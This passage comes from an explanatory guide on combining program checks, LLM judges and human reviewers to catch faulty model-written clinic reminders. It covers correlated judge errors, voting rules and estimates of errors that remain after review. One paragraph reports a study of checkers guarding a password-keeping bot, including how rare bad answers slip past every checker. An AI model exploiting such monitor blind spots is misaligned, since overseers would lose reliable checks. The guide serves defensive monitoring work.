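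Readers can also complement each other. In *Man or machine* (Bick, Blom and colleagues, 2024), three language professionals and a rule-based spelling and grammar checker called DanProof checked about 200,000 words of published Danish newspaper text, half from 1999 and half from 2019.

| Checker | Errors found, 1999 | Found by no other checker | Errors found, 2019 | Found by no other checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
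| Person A | 46.4% | 3.5% | 41.2% | 5.6% |
| Person B | 48.0% | 8.8% | 35.6% | 10.3% |
| Person C | 57.1% | 3.1% | 43.8% | 5.2% |
| DanProof | 73.3% | 16.4% | 71.7% | 23.6% |

Every additional checker found something new. In the 2019 texts, person B found the fewest errors overall but the most errors that the other two people and DanProof had missed. The clinic should therefore choose a second reviewer by how many errors that person finds that the other checks miss, which may not match their overall detection rate.

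DanProof added the most, but 36% of its marks in the 2019 texts were false alarms, compared with at most 9% for any human checker. All the detection rates are too high, because the researchers could count only errors that at least one of the four checkers had found.

### How far models' errors coincide

Running the same judge again is the easiest way to get a second verdict, but the runs tend to repeat each other's errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) measured the correlation between these errors on a test in which judges pick the better of two answers. It was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one run, 47.5% with a majority vote of three and 48.2% with a majority vote of five. Repetition can average out random changes in a judge's verdict but not a systematic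 bias, as *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) also notes.

Judges from different developers also share many errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on another test of choosing the better answer. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. With that correlation and an error rate of 8%, when one judge is wrong, a second is also wrong about 60% of the time. The errors of Peng and colleagues' leading judges seem to have overlapped less, perhaps because the requirements were clearer.

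A panel's size therefore says little about how much evidence it provides. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates the number of independent votes that k judges are worth as

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where ρ is now the average correlation between their errors. Kohli asked nine judges from seven model families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their average correlation was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independence would predict fewer than one. When they all gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time.

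Some of those errors may be defensible readings, because the correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. That would make the models appear to err together more than they do. But the panel was also worth only about two votes on a test with fixed answers.

Choosing judges from different developers doesn't reliably stop them from making the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer agreed more often when both were wrong, but so did models that were more accurate. In Kohli's panel, the three most correlated pairs were all models from different companies. Hossain and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.07) between leading models and small open ones, but the small models were right only about 66% of the time. Adding five of them to six leading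 models doubled the panel's effective votes and raised its majority accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. A panel of just GPT, Claude and Grok scored 93.3%.

A large panel of models may not select the right answer even when one of its members gives it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong option. High confidence doesn't rule out a shared error either. The models that Rao and Callison-Burch tested usually repeated another judge's most confident errors.

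### Pairing a model with a person

A model seems less likely to make the same errors as a person than as another model. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, compared people's answers with those of Claude Sonnet and Gemini models on tasks such as checking facts and spotting unsafe plans. Errors correlated at 0.41 between people and a model, and at 0.60 between the two models. If the same correlations applied to the clinic's misses, two reviewers who each miss 40% of the 50 near misses would both miss about 13 if one was a person and the other a model, and about 15 if both were models, a small but useful difference.

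The benefit of adding a human check may disappear if the person sees the model's answer first. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, people working alone were right 36.7% of the time, while people who saw the model's candidate answers were right 20.6% of the time. People detected 89.7% of unsafe plans without the model's answers and 81.2% with them. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't establish cause and effect. Still, it takes little effort to have the person record a verdict before seeing the model judge's verdict.

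When a person and the model disagree, confidence is a poor way to choose between them. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), people were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the items, but choosing by confidence raised accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points over the model alone. The clinic has an easier task because it can settle most disagreements by checking the preparation sheet.

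None of these correlations comes from appointment reminders. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), which discusses doctors who work with language models, recommends that each site measure the overlap on its own cases. The clinic could give both reviewers a set of reminders it knows are faulty and count how many both miss.

### Flagging on one vote or on most

The clinic also has to decide how many reviewers must object before it holds a reminder. If n independent reviewers each flag a reminder with probability r, the probability that at least k of them flag it is

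Σᵢ₌ₖⁿ C(n, i) × rⁱ × (1 − r)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i reviewers from n. Using the detection rate for r gives the rule's detection rate, and using the false alarm rate gives its false alarm rate.

The table applies this to 1,000 reminders, 50 of which are near misses. Each reviewer catches 60% of the near misses and flags 3% of the correct reminders. The third column assumes that no reviewer can detect 15 of the near misses and that each reviewer catches 30 of the other 35.

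| Rule | Caught if misses are independent | Caught with 15 shared misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 30 | 30 | about 28 |
| Any of three flags | 47 | 35 | 83 |
| Most of three flag | 32 | 33 | 3 |

Flagging an output when any reviewer objects catches far more errors if the reviewers have different blind spots, but it also raises many false alarms. Requiring most reviewers to object removes nearly all the false alarms but catches few extra errors. If the reviewers share a large blind spot, the "any" rule loses most of its advantage and still raises just as many false alarms. If they also share false alarms, the "any" rule would raise fewer than 83 false alarms and the "most" rule more than 3.

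A test with real judges shows the same tradeoff. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 models judged feedback that language models had written on students' faulty programs. People had found about 7.5% of the feedback invalid. A majority vote rejected 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting an item when at least four judges voted against it raised this to 30.9% and still passed 95.5% of the valid feedback. In a batch of 1,000 items, the four-vote rule would catch about 23 of the 75 invalid ones and reject about 42 valid ones.

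Rejecting an item whenever any one of the 14 judges rejected it would have caught more, but no voting rule can catch errors that every judge misses, and all 14 missed at least 26% of the invalid feedback. This rule would also have rejected up to 42% of the valid feedback, because only about 58% of it passed all 14 judges. These judges are now old, and newer ones may do much better.

For the clinic, it makes sense to let any model judge refer a reminder to a person, who decides whether the fault is real. A false alarm then takes up a couple of minutes instead of causing an unnecessary rewrite.

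Calculations like the one in the table can also be too optimistic when some faulty outputs are harder to catch than others. Watts and Sokol, in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, tested a customer-service bot that was supposed to keep a password secret. The bot released an answer only if at least four of six checkers approved it. They predicted that 2.2% of released answers would reveal the password if they treated all bad answers as equally easy to catch, and 4.2% if they allowed for differences between answers. The actual rate was 3.2%.

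Watts and Sokol also calculate that enough checkers could reduce failures to one in a trillion. But they based the calculation for this bot on only 11 bad answers, too few to rule out a rare kind of bad answer that the checkers always approve.

### Two estimates of the errors that remain

The clinic can estimate how many errors remain after review by planting some beforehand. Because it knows how many it planted, it can calculate the share that reviewers catch. Suppose reviewers catch 15 of 20 planted errors and also find 30 real ones. If they catch real errors at the same 75% rate, the batch contained 30 / 0.75 = 40 real errors, and 10 remain. Planting errors also helps to keep reviewers alert.

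With only 20 planted errors, that estimate is rough. A result of 15 out of 20 is compatible with a true detection rate of about 53% to 89%, so between about 4 and 26 real errors could remain.

The other method needs two reviewers who work separately but no planted errors. Suppose one finds 20 errors, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The first reviewer found 10 of the second reviewer's 15, which suggests a detection rate of two-thirds. If 20 errors are two-thirds of the total, there were 30. The two reviewers found 25 different errors between them, so 5 remain. In general, if the reviewers find a and b errors, with c in common:

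total errors ≈ ab / c

errors that both missed ≈ (a − c)(b − c) / c

*Cardinalities in proofreading* (Klazar, 2025) credits the mathematician George Pólya with applying this estimate to proofreaders in 1975. According to Cut the Knot's *Proofreading Example*, statisticians had already published it in 1949, and demographers use it to estimate the number of events such as births. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* recounts that software teams have used such methods, known as capture-recapture, since 1992.

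The estimate of how many errors remain depends heavily on how many errors both reviewers found. If the lists shared 8 errors instead of 10, the estimate would rise from 5 to between 10 and 11. If they shared none, the formula would give no answer. The clinic should therefore combine several batches before using the formula, and count only confirmed errors.

This method needs each reviewer's separate findings, which are lost when a meeting produces only a single list. Panko complains that none of the inspections of working spreadsheets in the review had several people report their findings separately, so nobody could estimate how many errors the inspectors had missed.

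### Why both estimates tend to be too low

The first estimate assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. They are often easier, because the person who plants them thinks of obvious mistakes. If reviewers catch 75% of the planted errors but only 50% of the real ones, the 30 real errors they found came from a total of 60, so 30 remain, three times the estimate. Studies of spreadsheet-checking software provide some evidence of such a gap. Panko cites one in which such programs caught 27% of planted errors, and another in which testers using them found far fewer of the errors that developers had really made.

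The two-reviewer estimate fails when both people overlook the same errors. If the example above also had 15 errors that neither reviewer could see, the lists would still contain 20 and 15 errors with 10 in common. The formula would still give 5 remaining errors, but the real number would be 20.

Even a partial blind spot can make the estimate too low. Suppose a batch has 20 easy errors that each reviewer finds 90% of the time and 20 hard ones that each finds 20% of the time. Each reviewer finds about 22, with 17 in common. The formula gives a total of about 28.5, which suggests that one or two errors remain, when there are actually 13. The overlap is almost all easy errors, so it makes both reviewers look better than they are.

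Tierney (1983), in *The hazards of optimal proofreading*, warns that, for this reason, a proofreading model with one fixed detection rate can be "extremely misleading". *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* confirms the problem, reporting substantial underestimates and no sufficiently accurate model with fewer than four inspectors. A clinic with two reviewers therefore won't get accurate enough estimates even from more elaborate models that allow for differences between errors.

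The formula will instead give too high a total if one reviewer concentrates on dates and the other on omissions, because their lists will share few faults. For this estimate, both reviewers should look for every kind of fault.

Shared blind spots can affect planted errors too. A staff member who never considers the side effects of leaving out an instruction won't plant that kind of error, and colleagues with the same training may not look for it. The clinic can reduce the problem by planting copies of failures that patients or outside staff have reported, but it should still treat both estimates as closer to a minimum than a best guess.

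### A full arrangement for 1,000 reminders

Suppose 50 of the clinic's 1,000 reminders are near misses, and the clinic combines program checks, a model judge and a person. The following rates are all assumptions, which the clinic would have to replace with its own measurements:

- The program checks catch 20 of the 50 near misses and wrongly flag 1% of the correct reminders.
- The judge gives a separate verdict on each of the ten requirements. It catches 60% of the near misses that the programs accepted. It wrongly flags 0.5% of met requirements, independently of each other, which adds up to about 5% of correct reminders.
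- The person reads every flagged reminder and confirms 90% of the real faults, because the flag names a requirement to check.
- The person also reads 100 reminders picked at random from those that the programs and the judge accepted. Errors are rare there, so the person catches only 50% of them.
- The person wrongly rejects 3% of correct reminders in either group and spends two minutes on each reminder.

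| Stage | Reminders checked | Near misses among them | Near misses caught | False alarms | Human hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program checks | 1,000 | 50 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Judge | 970 | 30 | 18 | 46 | 0 |
| Person, flagged reminders | 94 | 38 | 34 | 2 | 3.1 |
| Person, random sample | 100 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 3 | 3.3 |

The programs and the judge accept 906 reminders, of which 12 are faulty. Checking a random sample catches fewer than one of these on average, so about 11 are sent. The person also wrongly clears 4 of the 38 flagged near misses, so about 15 faulty reminders reach patients in total. The person spends roughly six and a half hours reading.

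Reading all 1,000 reminders without any other checks would take the person 33 hours, and if they caught 60% of the near misses, 20 would get through. The combined arrangement takes a fifth of the time and lets fewer errors through. Neither time includes repairs, and the combined arrangement also takes time to set up.

The advantage in accuracy depends on the assumptions. About 23 faulty reminders get through if the judge catches only 30% of what the programs miss, or if the judge performs as assumed but the person confirms only 70% of the flagged faults. In either case, the clinic would still save most of the reading time but would send out slightly more errors than if the person worked alone. Improving the confirmation step can therefore help as much as buying a better judge.

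The judge's 60% detection rate applies only to near misses that the programs missed. Testing the judge on all 50 would give a misleading figure. It might catch all 20 that the programs catch, such as badly formatted dates, and 18 of the other 30, for an overall detection rate of 76%. Multiplying the programs' 60% miss rate by the judge's 24% miss rate would then suggest that only about 7 near misses get past both, when the real number is 12.

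### Why the clinic must read some accepted reminders

The random sample takes more than half of the person's time and catches almost no errors. It is meant to measure the errors that the other checks can't detect.

Suppose a new version of the model starts adding "stop taking your tablets the day before" to 60 more reminders, and neither the programs nor the judge has a requirement that covers it. The number of flags hardly changes, so the clinic's records look normal, but about 72 of the accepted reminders are now faulty. The sample of 100 would contain about 8 of them, and the person would catch about 4 instead of the usual one or none.

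Reading only the riskiest outputs can't replace this sample. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) ranked translations from Pali by estimated risk. Reviewing the riskiest 20% would have caught about 40% of the major errors, and reviewing the riskiest 40% about 63%. A panel of language models decided what counted as an error, so the ranking may have missed even more.

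*Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives a formula for the error rate among outputs that go out without a review:

error rate = π(1 − R) / (1 − b)

Here π is the prevalence, R is the share of faulty outputs that the checks select for review, and b is the share of all outputs selected. For the clinic's flagged reminders, this is 0.05 × (1 − 0.76) / (1 − 0.094), or about 1.3% (12 out of 906). The clinic needs the random sample as well as the flags to calculate this, because both π and R depend on the errors that nobody flagged.

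But one batch gives only a crude estimate. If the person finds no errors in 100 sampled reminders, the true error rate could still be about 3%, even if they catch every error in the sample. If they catch only half, the rate could be about 6%, or more than 50 of the accepted reminders. A sample of 100 will usually reveal a sudden large failure, but the clinic needs to combine perhaps ten batches to measure an error rate near 1%.

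The clinic also has to correct for the errors the person misses. If the person finds 7 errors in 1,000 reminders sampled from ten batches, but catches only half of the errors there, the real rate is about 1.4%. The clinic can estimate the person's detection rate by planting errors, though the estimate will probably be too high.

The sampled reminders should go into the same queue as the flagged ones, without labels. About 20% of the queue would then be faulty, compared with 1.3% of the sample alone, which should make the person less likely to expect no errors. The person can read each reminder against the full list before opening any flag. That would take longer for the flagged reminders, but it keeps the judge's verdict from influencing the first reading. Nobody has tested this exact arrangement.
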